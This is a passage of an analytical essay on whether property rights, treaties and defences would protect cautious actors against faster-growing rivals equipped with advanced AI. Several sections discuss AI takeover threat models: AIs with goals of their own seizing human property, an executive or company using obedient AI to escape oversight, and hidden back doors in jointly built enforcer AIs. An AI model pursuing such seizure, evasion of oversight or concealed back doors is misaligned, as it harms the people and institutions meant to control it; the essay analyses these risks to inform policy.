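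Salib and Goldstein observe that foreign companies and immigrants without citizenship often have no vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless, because that would destroy the benefits of dealing with them. This protection is strongest for someone whose future trade is worth more than their existing property.

### Who holds title when growth speeds up

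When the law protects existing holdings, what people own at the start matters a great deal. Ada and Ben began with equal incomes, but which of them prospered depended on who owned a single plot of land.

Ada could easily have lost that advantage in a fair sale. If the interest rate is 5 per cent and nobody expects rents to rise, a plot that rents for 10 a year is worth 200. If she had sold at that price and bought bonds, she would still receive 10 a year. Once rents reached 40, that income would rent only a quarter of a plot, and she needs half a plot.

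Korinek and Stiglitz expect humans to be tempted to sell land and energy to autonomous AIs, because humans may be less patient and the AIs could earn more from the resources and so offer more. An expansionist principal could tempt its slower neighbours in the same way. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest banning such sales. Because energy gets used up, they suggest giving people permanent rights to a regular supply, or an income that rises with the price of energy. The Reviewer could adopt a milder rule on its own by only leasing its land for short terms. It would miss some good sales, but its rent would keep up with the market.

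### Claiming what nobody owns yet

Owning property gives an actor no claim to unowned resources, so the law needs a rule for acquiring them. Suppose an asteroid contains 400 units of resources and all four principals could reach it.

If the law gives the prize to whoever comes first, the four principals will race for it. Each would spend 75 units, or 300 in total, to win a prize worth 400, assuming that each principal's expected share of the prize equals its share of the spending, as in the earlier contest between two players for a galaxy. If the Reviewer stayed at home to debate, the other three would spend about 89 units each and the Reviewer would get nothing.

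The law could instead give each principal an equal share of 100 units, which would remove the reason to race. But it would have to fix the list of claimants in advance. If the Pure Expansionist could register as seven separate firms, it would get 280 units and the other principals would get 40 each. Equal shares for every person would have the same weakness as equal votes, since a group could copy its members to get more of them.

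An auction would also prevent a race. The Pure Expansionist could win it by borrowing against the asteroid's value, and a public authority could divide the proceeds equally among the four principals.

| Rule | Pure Expansionist's net gain | Reviewer's net gain | Lost to racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, and all four race | 25 | 25 | 300 |
| First come, and the Reviewer stays out | 44 | 0 | 267 |
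| Equal shares | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Auction at a price of 200 | 250 | 50 | 0 |
| Auction at a price of 360 | 130 | 90 | 0 |

A first-come rule is bad even for the Pure Expansionist if others race as hard as it does. The Pure Expansionist benefits only when they are too slow or cautious to compete, in which case it could take nearly everything with little effort. An auction gives it the whole asteroid but makes it compensate its rivals. The price will be high only if someone else can make a serious bid, so auctions would protect the Reviewer less as the Pure Expansionist grew richer. The authority could reduce this problem by leasing the asteroid for limited periods and raising the rent as the asteroid's value rose.

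### Taxing scarce resources

Taxes and redistribution are as much a part of the legal order as property rights are. Korinek and Stiglitz compare them to insurance. If people could have insured themselves before knowing whether they would be workers or innovators, the winners from AI would now be compensating the losers. Redistribution substitutes for that insurance, which nobody could buy.

Land is especially suitable to tax because a tax cannot reduce the amount of land. In the valley with 4,000 workers, suppose all 100 human workers are in Ben's position. Paying each of them 10 units a year would restore what they had left at the start and would cost 1,000 units, or 5 per cent of all rents. Ada would pay 1 unit and still have 9 left, compared with 5 before the machines arrived. Albrecht's objection that taxes discourage investment applies more strongly to taxes on machines and other capital.

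A heavy land tax would put pressure on the Reviewer, however, because owners would owe the tax even on unused land. If the Reviewer left ten plots empty while its assembly debated how to use them, a 5 per cent tax on rents of 20 units a plot would cost it 10 units a year. A 50 per cent tax on rents of 40 would cost it 200. It might then have to sell the land, or lease it to a faster rival, before the assembly had decided. The law could exempt unused land, but then the Pure Expansionist could claim vast territories and hold them tax-free.

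## Whether the law would hold against a much stronger party

The Reviewer's title deeds protect its property only if its rivals have reason to respect them. If no court or police force is strong enough to punish those rivals, whether the Reviewer keeps its property depends on what they would gain by taking it and what they would lose by trying.

### When seizure pays

Say a dominant power holds 90 of the world's 100 units and a weaker party holds the other 10. If they fight, the winner takes everything that survives. If military strength rises with the square of resources, the dominant power's chance of winning is:

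> 90² / (90² + 10²) = 98.8%

If the fighting destroys 5 units, the dominant power can expect 98.8 per cent of the remaining 95, or 93.8 units. It already has 90, so it gains from seizure. If the fighting destroys 10 units, it can expect only 88.9 and does better to leave its neighbour alone. It breaks even when the fighting destroys 8.9 units.

If the dominant power's chance of winning only matched its 90 per cent share, seizure would never be worthwhile, because on average it would end up with 90 per cent of a smaller total. The result therefore depends heavily on how steeply strength rises with resources, which nobody knows for wars fought by AI.

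| Stronger side's share | Its chance of winning, if strength rises with the square | Seizure pays if fighting destroys less than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Never pays |
| 60% | 69% | 13.3% of the total |
| 71% | 86% | 17.2% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 8.9% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 1.0% |

The stronger side is most tempted to attack when it has about 71 per cent. Above that share, it is more certain to win, but there is less left to take. A very small party may not be able to do much damage, though. It needs a way to ensure that an attack destroys at least as much as the small party owns, so that the winner finishes with no more than it had at the start, however lopsided the war.

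### A promise that a growing power cannot make

Because fighting destroys things, there is always some bargain that both sides would prefer to it. In the example where war destroys 5 units, the weaker party can expect only 1.2 units from fighting. If it handed over 5 units instead, it would keep 5 and its rival would have 95, so both would be better off than after a war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon explains why states sometimes fight anyway. One reason is that they have secrets about their strength and resolve, and an incentive to bluff. Another is that nobody can make them keep the bargain.

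After handing over 5 units, the weaker party could expect only about 0.3 units from a war, so its rival could demand most of what remained. If the weaker party foresees this, it may fight over the first 5 units. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns believed Stalin would use the advantage to press for more, and Finland and the Soviet Union went to war.

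Growth can cause the same problem without any transfer of territory. Suppose the Reviewer and the Reinvestor are equally strong now, but the Reinvestor will soon have 90 per cent of their resources. It can promise to leave the Reviewer its half, and may even mean it. Once it is stronger, it will have reason to ask for more, and nothing binds its later self to the promise. In Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, the declining side prefers to attack at once if:

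> Δ × (1 − d) > d

Here Δ is the rise in the other side's chance of winning from one period to the next, and d is the fraction of the total that fighting destroys. The condition assumes that both sides care almost as much about the future as the present. If the Reinvestor's chance of winning is about to rise from 50 to 98.8 per cent, the Reviewer gains by attacking if war would destroy less than about a third of the total. If the same change came in ten equal steps, with a chance to renegotiate after each, the Reviewer would gain by attacking only if war would destroy less than about 4.7 per cent.

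Large, rapid shifts in power are therefore the dangerous ones, and fast AI-driven growth could produce them. In this model the cautious party starts the war. Fearon explains that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion, while a rising state prefers to wait. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that the standard models predict this pattern, yet Germany and Japan were rising when they entered the Second World War. Still, an intelligent Pure Expansionist might obey the law scrupulously until it was strong enough to ignore it.

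*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the argument to a state close to building superintelligence and finds a significant risk that its rivals would attack first.

The cost of staying armed can also lead to war. If two states have 100 units each and must each spend 20 on weapons indefinitely, each has 80 left to enjoy. If a war would destroy a tenth of everything and each state had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect 90 units on average, and the winner would have no rival left to arm against. Powell treats this as a separate cause of war because it doesn't require a shift in power.

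A rising state could avoid an attack by giving away some of its new strength. This is how Fearon interprets an old European custom in which states that gained territory sometimes allowed their neighbours compensating gains. The Reinvestor could likewise share its factory designs with the Reviewer, but it would then lose the lead it had been saving for.

### Why the strong might keep the law

There are usually several strong parties, and they need secure property among themselves to trade, lend and build. If they rob a weak neighbour together, each may wonder whether the others will rob it next.

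Guive Assadi gives the example of Alaska, whose property is worth roughly $1 trillion even without federal holdings. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it and would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because seizing all of it would destroy trust in property everywhere.

Even a small fear of this kind could be enough to deter a robbery. Suppose three fast-growing principals hold 3,800 units and the Reviewer holds 200. Taking the Reviewer's property would make the three about 5 per cent richer. If they discount the future at 5 per cent a year, the robbery stops being worthwhile once it adds more than about 1 in 380 to a robber's yearly chance of losing everything.

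Assadi's main evidence that expropriation is ruinous comes from Russia, where the Bolsheviks seized industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921. In an interview with AXRP, he said that industrial output fell by 80 per cent, the grain harvest by 40 per cent, and the population of Moscow and Petrograd (now St Petersburg) by almost 60 per cent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so seizure cannot explain the whole collapse. The case is also a poor guide to what happens when the strong rob one small group, because the Bolsheviks took property from almost everyone who had any.

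The strong could instead limit the law's protection to themselves. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that nobody who sees a farmer take a hen's eggs thinks the farmer is a thief. It also describes a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. We would not expect the mice to stay in charge, even though we could not predict when they would be overthrown.

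Assadi answers that a party that is strong today may become weak later. He imagines humans alongside three grades of AI, each more capable than the last. The weakest grade might consider helping to rob humans, on the grounds that humans no longer do anything useful. But better AI will eventually make that grade useless too, so it has reason to fear a rule that the useless lose their property.

Both arguments concern AIs with goals of their own. If every AI obeys its owner, the contest is between human owners with similar tools, and no difference of species marks who may be robbed. The strong would have to decide that on some other basis, such as nationality, religion or wealth, as people often have.

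Salib and Goldstein's argument that trade can be worth more than loot is also weaker here, because trade protects the Reviewer only while its rivals need something they cannot take by force and run themselves. A power station would keep producing energy for a conqueror, but a skilled and willing workforce might stop working.

### England, the Cherokee and the Indian princes

The best-known historical argument about powerful rulers and property concerns England, where Stuart kings forced wealthy subjects to lend them money and Charles II suspended payments to his bankers in 1672. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast argue that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 made the Crown's promises believable, because the Crown now needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes and Parliament had shown that it could remove a king. Lenders became willing to risk far more,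 and government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term government loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to 3 per cent in the 1730s.

The economic historian Gregory Clark later found that returns on private land and capital hardly changed in 1688, so private owners may have felt safe already. The case is encouraging about governments that borrow, but Parliament was no longer much weaker than the king, who kept his promises partly because the people he had made them to could punish him.

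The Cherokee could not do that. The United States guaranteed their remaining lands in a 1791 treaty, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force there. Federal troops nevertheless began to round up the Cherokee in 1838. About 16,000 people had to move west, and thousands died. Assadi attributes the policy to racist ideology and to the government's lack of police to keep settlers off Cherokee land. He doubts that it served American interests, because other tribes became less willing to trust American offers and the wars with them grew worse.

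Even so, the seizures did not make settlers doubt their own titles, and the American economy grew quickly. This is strong evidence that a society can protect property among insiders while taking it from outsiders. Congress even used the law to take land, passing an act in 1887 to divide reservations into private plots and open much of the rest to settlers. Tribal land shrank from about 138 million acres to about 48 million by 1934.

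India's princes did much better. Britain annexed several of their states in the years before the revolt of 1857, but after suppressing the revolt it promised to respect the rights of the remaining princes. More than 500 princely states still existed when British rule ended in 1947. Assadi notes that some royal houses older than British rule kept their lands until 1948. The princes governed cheaply on Britain's behalf, and the revolt had shown how expensive further annexations could be.

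Independent India, a new and stronger power, then absorbed the princes' states and guaranteed the princes annual payments in its constitution. About two decades later, in 1971, Parliament amended the constitution to end the payments. By then it no longer needed the princes' cooperation.

Tasmania's inhabitants had the least protection. British settlers slaughtered many of them in a brief colonial war, and the authorities sent the survivors to a penal settlement. According to Assadi, the settlers had no Tasmanian authorities to negotiate with. He concludes that expropriation is most likely when two societies meet suddenly and share no legal system. This is some reassurance for principals who have traded for decades under the same courts, although the Cherokee had also dealt with the United States for decades before losing their land.

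### Would states still need their citizens?

These cases suggest that weak owners keep their property when the strong need something from them or fear what they could do. Advanced AI could remove both reasons. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their people largely because they depend on them for taxes, labour and soldiers. Oil-rich states that don't need to tax their citizens tend to be less responsive to them. A state that could tax AI companies and run its offices and police with AI would be in a similar position.

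Even a dictator needs human guards, who can refuse orders or join a coup. Replacing them with machines that always obeyed would remove that check, and AI surveillance could stop protests before they grew. AI-drafted laws might also become too complicated for citizens to understand or challenge.

Redistribution would not restore the balance, because people who lived on payments from the state would lose their leverage over it as taxpayers, and the state would gain leverage over them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think it isn't enough for each AI to do what its designers intend, because the institutions around the AIs could still stop serving most people.

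The argument is most worrying for an individual citizen who owns only shares. A city-state like the Reviewer, with its own AI and defences, would depend less on anyone's goodwill. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while people still did essential work, governments would still need them.

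*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that owners could lose control even if nobody took their property. Landowning aristocrats had most of the capital and political power at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Within 100 to 200 years they had at most a minor role, in many countries without any violence. Factories and railways earned more than farmland, and their founders often reinvested their own profits instead of selling shares to the aristocrats. If existing owners captured 99 per cent of each new round of growth, their share could halve after about 69 rounds. If they captured only half, their share could fall below 1 per cent after seven.

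The essay is mainly about AIs that accumulate wealth for themselves, which obedient AIs would not do. But new human owners could displace old ones in the same way. The essay also argues that shareholders have little control over managers, who know more about the business. Obedient AI could help shareholders check what managers do. However, *Keeping capital is the challenge* warns that as convincing fakes spread, owners may find it harder to prove what they own or verify that they are receiving everything they are owed.

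### Whom would a company's AI obey?

*On owning galaxies* argues against the idea that shares in an AI company will one day buy galaxies. It describes property rights as entries in government databases that hold only while someone has the power to enforce them. The Aztecs, for example, had plenty of gold, and the Spanish took it. In his reply to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Zvi Mowshowitz also doubts that property rights will hold at that scale, and he finds it odd that an essay proposing steep taxes on wealth assumes they will.

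Much of *On owning galaxies* assumes that a superintelligent AI would want the universe for itself. Obedience removes that danger, but another of the post's examples still applies. If a chief executive has an AI that obeys only him, he might stay in his job even after the board exercises its legal right to dismiss him.

In the comments, the writer Scott Alexander argued that property might survive, as one possibility among many. He expects AI to follow a published specification that tells it to serve users, respect national law and defer to some kind of board. A chief executive who wanted to change this would have to get past the company's safety researchers, its shareholders and the government. Alexander compares this to a hospital director trying to get the staff to poison the 1 per cent of patients he dislikes. Policy-makers and company leaders are also rich, so they would have reason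 to keep money valuable.

A critic replied that a leader could fill the key posts with loyal people, as Stalin did. Alexander answered that safety teams at OpenAI had repeatedly left, criticised its chief executive and founded competitors, which suggests their loyalty is hard to secure. Another commenter asked whether the company as a whole might align its AI to itself at everyone else's expense. This is the harder case, since colleagues who would resist a coup against the company might go along with a coup by the company if it made them all richer.

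"Every AI obeys its owner" is ambiguous when the owner is a company. A shareholder could own a thousandth of the company and have no influence over its AI's instructions. Alexander's picture protects such shareholders only if outsiders can check what those instructions are and who may change them.

### AI as judge and police

Obedient AI might enforce agreements better than people do, because it would not take bribes, lose interest or retire, and it could check compliance continuously. But human officials sometimes protect property by refusing an illegal order. If a president ordered an army of obedient machines to confiscate the Reviewer's power stations, they would all comply. An AI that enforces a constitution therefore has to obey the constitution even when the people who hold office under it order otherwise.

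Rival principals could try to build such an enforcer together. Assadi discusses "treaty bots", AI systems that the parties to an agreement design jointly to enforce it. One party might hide a back door in the design, and a less skilled party might miss it. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that this problem rules out treaty bots for humans bargaining with superintelligent AIs, because humans could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them. The Reviewer would be in a better position, since its own AI could inspect the design. But a rival with 90 times as much computing power could probably hide a flaw well enough that the Reviewer's AI would miss it.

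The enforcer would also need some means of making the stronger party comply. If the stronger party held 90 units and the weaker 10, the enforcer would only have to ensure that seizure would use up more than 8.9 of the stronger party's units, which it might do without being able to win a war. The parties would have to build an enforcer with this power while they were still fairly equal, because a dominant power has little reason to accept a constraint it can avoid. A rising power might agree at that stage, since a believable limit on its later conduct could keep others from attacking it early.

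### Law in space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the main law on who may own things beyond the Earth. Article II rules out "national appropriation by claim of sovereignty, by means of use or occupation", or by any other means. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* describes the dispute over whether this wording forbids appropriation by anyone or only by states, and whether it covers resources a miner has already removed or only the ground they came from.

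Several countries have chosen the narrower reading. A 2015 American law lets citizens own and sell resources they extract in space, but disclaims any national sovereignty there. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, followed by the United Arab Emirates and Japan. In October 2020 the United States and its first partners signed the Artemis Accords, which state that extraction is not inherently national appropriation. The Economic Report of the President (2021) presents the Accords as part of an effort to encourage private investment in space.

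The Stimson Center, a think tank, objects that extraction implies ownership or a licence, which the treaty's wording seems to exclude. It also points out that China and Russia have refused to join, and that rules don't work if only your friends follow them. Oddly, under the narrow reading, a fast-growing company that dismantled an entire asteroid and kept the material would own all of it without ever having claimed the asteroid.

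National courts enforce these laws and can fine a company or seize its assets on Earth. Settlers who left for good would have no assets within their reach. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Outrunning the Law* (2015) that fast settlers could escape the authority of those they left behind. If settlers broke the rules in a galaxy a million light years away, the news would take a million years to arrive, and police would need at least another million to get there.

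Some settlers could permanently escape any law made on Earth. Sandberg points out that a group with a large enough head start can settle places that nobody behind it will ever reach. By Ord's estimates, a head start of a million years would put about 4 million galaxies out of reach of anyone following.

Settlers might still be safe from one another. Sandberg assumes that nobody can profitably seize a settled system, because its owners could destroy its resources rather than surrender them. The attacker would then have used up fuel and ships and gained nothing, unless it wanted something other than resources. But this threat protects whoever holds the system, including a settler who broke an agreement to get there first.

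Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) therefore proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI to enforce a narrow set of rules: respect others' property, do not destroy the universe and do not create astronomical suffering. The AI would stay more powerful than anyone in its colony and would let no probe leave without a copy of itself. It could also limit wasteful racing and enforce contracts between distant colonies, which otherwise might not learn for millions of years that a partner had cheated.

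The guards would have to be extraordinarily reliable. If there were one in each of the roughly 20 billion reachable galaxies, they would all have to work. For a 99 per cent chance of that, assuming they failed independently, each guard's chance of failing would have to be less than about 1 in 2 trillion. If the guards were identical, one bug could affect every colony at once. Different designs would reduce that danger, but each new design might have a flaw of its own.

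A bad set of rules could also last for billions of years, and the surveillance might have to cover every large factory. Forethought suggests that the guards could switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. It would probably oppose the whole plan without a guarantee that the guards would enforce only the narrow rules.

Everyone able to launch a probe would have to accept the guards before the first launch. If the Pure Expansionist left early without a guard, it could build as many unguarded probes as it liked at its first stop.

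## Agreements, world government and strong defences

Courts, treaties and guards on probes protect the Reviewer only if somebody can make its rivals comply. Assadi describes three conditions, any of which could in principle stop competition from deciding the future. A world government could ban practices that almost nobody wants but that make an actor more competitive. Separate states or firms could coordinate closely enough to give up such practices together. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its rivals and live as it chose.

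Assadi finds it difficult to see how humanity could choose its future without at least one of these. Anyone who agrees should put the chance of an evolutionary future at no less than:

> P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

If each factor is one half, the product is 12.5 per cent. The numbers in this table are only illustrations, and Assadi does not argue for any particular estimate.

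| Chance that no world government forms | Chance that coordination then fails | Chance that defence is then too weak | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 90% | 90% | 20% | 16.2% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.8% |

The true chance could be higher, because a world government might fail to use its power well. The possibility that extinction comes first lowers the chance proportionally, so a 20 per cent chance of extinction would reduce 12.5 per cent to 10 per cent.

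The last row suggests that moderate confidence at every step is enough to make the danger look small. But a world that failed to form a government would probably also be bad at other kinds of agreement, so the second factor should often be larger than the first.

The bound also assumes that unrestrained competition always leads to an outcome almost nobody would have chosen. If cautious actors could copy every winning strategy, competition might leave values much as they were. Someone who gave that outcome a 30 per cent chance would lower the bound from 12.5 per cent to about 9.

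### Changing what competition rewards

Bostrom argued in 2004 that if evolution by default favours ways of life that we would consider worthless, people can avoid disaster only by changing what evolution rewards, and that only a *singleton* could do so. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, which could be a world government but need not be. Bostrom sees no strong reason to expect that evolution will favour such ways of life, or to rule it out.

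Suppose the Pure Expansionist and the Reviewer start with equal holdings, which grow at 10 per cent and 7 per cent a year respectively. After a century, the Pure Expansionist would have 95 per cent of their combined holdings. If a world authority charged the Pure Expansionist 4 per cent of its holdings each year, its share would be 27 per cent. Selection would then favour the Reviewer, even though neither principal had changed its values.

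The authority would have to recognise a pure expansionist, which would have a strong incentive to pose as an ordinary investor. Charging everyone who grew fast would avoid that problem but would also punish the Reinvestor. The authority would also have to last, because if it collapsed after the first century, the Pure Expansionist would catch up with the Reviewer in about 33 years. Assadi points out that even a world government that survived for a million years would rule for only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth can still support life.

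Nobody knows whether a world government will form. Human societies have tended to organise on ever larger scales, from bands of foragers to superpowers, but no state has ruled the whole world. Existing global bodies have little power to compel anyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it believes are seeking weapons. A unifying movement could come from an unexpected direction. Assadi observes that someone wondering in the year 600 who might unite the Middle East and North Africa would have thought of the Persians and the Byzantines and missed the rise of Islam.

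Conquest is another route, perhaps for a country that had used a lead in AI to outgrow the rest of the world. Assadi adds that a country might need a smaller economic lead if it alone could block nuclear missiles.

### The costs of control from the top

The most obvious risk of world government is tyranny. Assadi quotes Bryan Caplan's warning that a worldwide totalitarian state could be unusually stable. Its rulers would see no better way of life abroad, and they could let science and the economy stagnate without any rival overtaking them. Stagnation might help them stay in power, because banning all change is easier than working out which changes threaten the regime. Obedient AI would increase this danger, since the rulers would no longer depend on human soldiers and officials.

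A well-meaning authority could also do great harm. It might protect established interests as guilds and monopolies do, impose one culture on everyone, or forbid the experiments through which people discover better ways to live. To prevent pure expansionism, it would need some control over who creates new minds, who settles space and how quickly anyone grows. Ambitious people would compete fiercely for those powers, so the contest the authority was supposed to end might continue inside it.

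A narrower authority could ban only pure expansionism. Most people would lose nothing they wanted, but the authority would still have to watch everyone to find offenders. It might need similar surveillance anyway to stop people from building weapons that could destroy civilisation, in which case watching for expansionists would require less extra surveillance.

Hanson warned that even if a civilisation suppressed its most competitive members, it could later meet and lose to an alien civilisation that had not.

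### Agreements without a ruler

Groups can sometimes restrain themselves without a government. Assadi gives an example from research by the political economist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey agreed to limit the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting places, then each moved along one spot a day, so everyone got a turn at the best spots. The fishers enforced the rules themselves. On a much larger scale, states agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

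Such agreements suit negative-sum races, because every participant would prefer the race to stop. They fail with a principal that values expansion for its own sake. The other three principals could still agree to contain it. If they together held 300 units to the Pure Expansionist's 100, they would probably be strong enough at first. But if the Pure Expansionist's holdings grew 5 percentage points a year faster than theirs, it would match their combined holdings after about 22 years. Meanwhile, each of the three would be tempted to leave containment to the other two.

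Even parties that want an agreement may fail to reach one because they keep secrets or cannot trust each other's promises. Assadi discusses several technologies that might help. A *zero-knowledge proof* is a mathematical method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A state might one day use something similar to prove that it could retaliate after an attack without revealing where its missiles are. Reliable lie detectors could help leaders prove they mean what they say.

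Deposits could make promises more believable. Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed that countries joining an environmental treaty deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they broke the rules. If cheating is worth 30 units and inspectors catch 60 per cent of cheats, the deposit must exceed 50 units to make cheating unprofitable. However, it would be difficult to find a holder that the strongest party could not rob.

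Inspection is also difficult when one side helps to write the software. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write warhead-inspection code that looked honest but could be made to cheat. The winning program could pass an object with very little nuclear material as a real weapon. A state using it could have dismantled fakes, received credit for disarming and kept its actual warheads. An obedient AI would write such code if its owner told it to.

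Prosperity might make people more willing to compromise. Suppose each doubling of wealth adds one point to the value of a ruler's life, and a war would double the ruler's wealth but carry a 5 per cent chance of killing the ruler. The war is worth the risk only if the ruler's life is worth less than 19 points. A ruler whose life is worth 12 points would fight, but after ten peaceful doublings it would be worth 22 points and the ruler would refuse. As Assadi says, this effect depends on a feature of present human psychology that could change. It also offers no protection against the Pure Expansionist, who values the last star system as much as the first.

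### How a race makes people careless

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely and 0 after a disaster, where e measures enmity, or how much the teams mind losing to each other.

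If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses:

> s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

Here Δ is the leader's advantage in capability over the next team. The second team could overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, but it would then be more likely to cause a disaster. It prefers to lose as long as (1 − e) × s is at least s − Δ, which gives the formula. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If e is 0.4, the chance falls to 50 per cent, and if e is 0.2, the leader takes every precaution.

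Surprisingly, information can make the race more dangerous. Suppose two teams each consider the other's victory as bad as a disaster, and each team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If each learns its own capability, or both teams' capabilities, the average chance rises to 67 per cent. Extra teams can also increase the danger, especially when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill.

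The disaster in the model is a badly built AI, which perfect obedience would largely rule out. But the same reasoning applies to any dangerous technology that obedient AI might help rival principals develop.

Giving everyone a faithful AI does not make them cooperate, and there is some evidence that it could make things worse. *Worse Together* (Paliskara et al., 2026) simulated four settings in which people shared resources. The group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone, as one would expect if each agent looks after its own user. But the shared agent is a very small singleton, and real rivals would first have to agree on its instructions and trust whoever ran it.

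### Three attempts in late 2026

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

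Their suggested metric, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Better models generally have lower perplexity, so an agreement could forbid anyone from going below a set level without further safeguards.

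Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. It would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for succeeding at tasks. Such training can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text.

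Such an agreement would bind only the developers that joined it. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped at a limit while Google, Meta or a Chinese developer continued, the outsider could overtake them. A member could also defect by training a model in secret or improving abilities that the agreement doesn't measure. Published figures would help members check on each other, but *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that if the talks failed, the companies would know more precisely how close the race was and might take fewer precautions.

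A limit on AI ability would also leave many differences between principals in place. The Reinvestor could still save more than its rivals, and the Pure Expansionist could run as many copies of a permitted AI as it could afford. The Reviewer would benefit mainly if the limit kept AI from working much faster than people could check its work.

On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 cannot force its members to comply, so the compact would affect companies mainly through national laws. Business Quarter reported in *Britain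 prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* that Burnham has indicated a dedicated British law should come after the international principles.

Human control is a reasonable aim if the danger is an AI that disobeys, but it does little about the rivalry between owners, because the Pure Expansionist already has full control of its AI. A rule requiring people to examine every important decision could slow the Delegator, but a vaguer oversight rule would let the Delegator appoint someone to approve whatever the AI proposed.

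### When defence is easier than attack

Strong defences would make agreement less necessary. Assadi suggests the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean as a precedent. Farmers displaced foragers from good land on the continents, but until ships improved, the sea protected foragers on remote islands like the Andamans, who did not need to match anyone's weapons.

Distance might protect settlers in space in a similar way. So might Sandberg's scorched-earth threat, in which the owners of a star system destroy it rather than surrender it. If a star system is worth 100 units and invading it uses up 10, the invasion is a net loss whenever the defenders can destroy more than 90 per cent of the system's value first. The threat deters invaders only if they believe it, and they may doubt it because defenders who have already lost gain nothing by carrying it out. To make it believable, the defenders could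 give an obedient AI irrevocable orders to destroy the system.

An invasion fleet must also stop when it arrives. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes an analysis that treats this as the fleet's fundamental weakness, because the fleet has to carry its braking fuel all the way. A perfect engine would need little fuel to stop, but by Sandberg's formula, a fusion rocket travelling at 87 per cent of light speed would need about 64,000 tonnes for each tonne of cargo.

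Attackers who only want to destroy things don't have to stop at their target. An 80,000 Hours podcast episode considers a laser fired at our galaxy from Andromeda, about 2.5 million light years away. The attackers would see their target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. They could predict a star's position well enough to hit it, along with any solar collectors fixed around it, but they would probably miss anything that kept changing course. After five million years, a ship that had changed its speed by one metre per second could be more than 1,000 times as far from its expected position as the Earth is from the sun.

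Distance therefore seems to offer better protection against conquest than against destruction. This matters because the most efficient structures may also be the easiest to hit. If a huge fixed array of solar collectors produced ten times as much as a fleet of moving habitats, settlers who had to live in the fleet for safety would give up 90 per cent of their potential output.

Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps an 80 per cent chance that defence will have the advantage in space in most respects. He infers that doing nothing about pure expansionists might lose about 20 per cent of the future's value. That is roughly right if expansionists ruin everything when attack is easier and nothing when defence is easier. But strong defences protect only what an actor already holds, and they make it more valuable to arrive first, because whoever claims a galaxy can then keep it. Greenblatt considers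 a race to launch probes, which could put reflective people at a disadvantage, a separate danger comparable in importance to pure expansionism.

His other worry is *vacuum decay*. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and if something pushed one small region into a lower state, the change could spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. If someone could trigger this deliberately, a group with very few resources could destroy all the galaxies within reach, however well defended they were. One participant in the same discussion put the chance that deliberate triggering is possible at around 40 per cent. If a million independent groups each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing it in a given century, the chance that at least one would is 63 per cent. Preventing this would require policing everywhere, so strong local defences could not replace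 a common authority.

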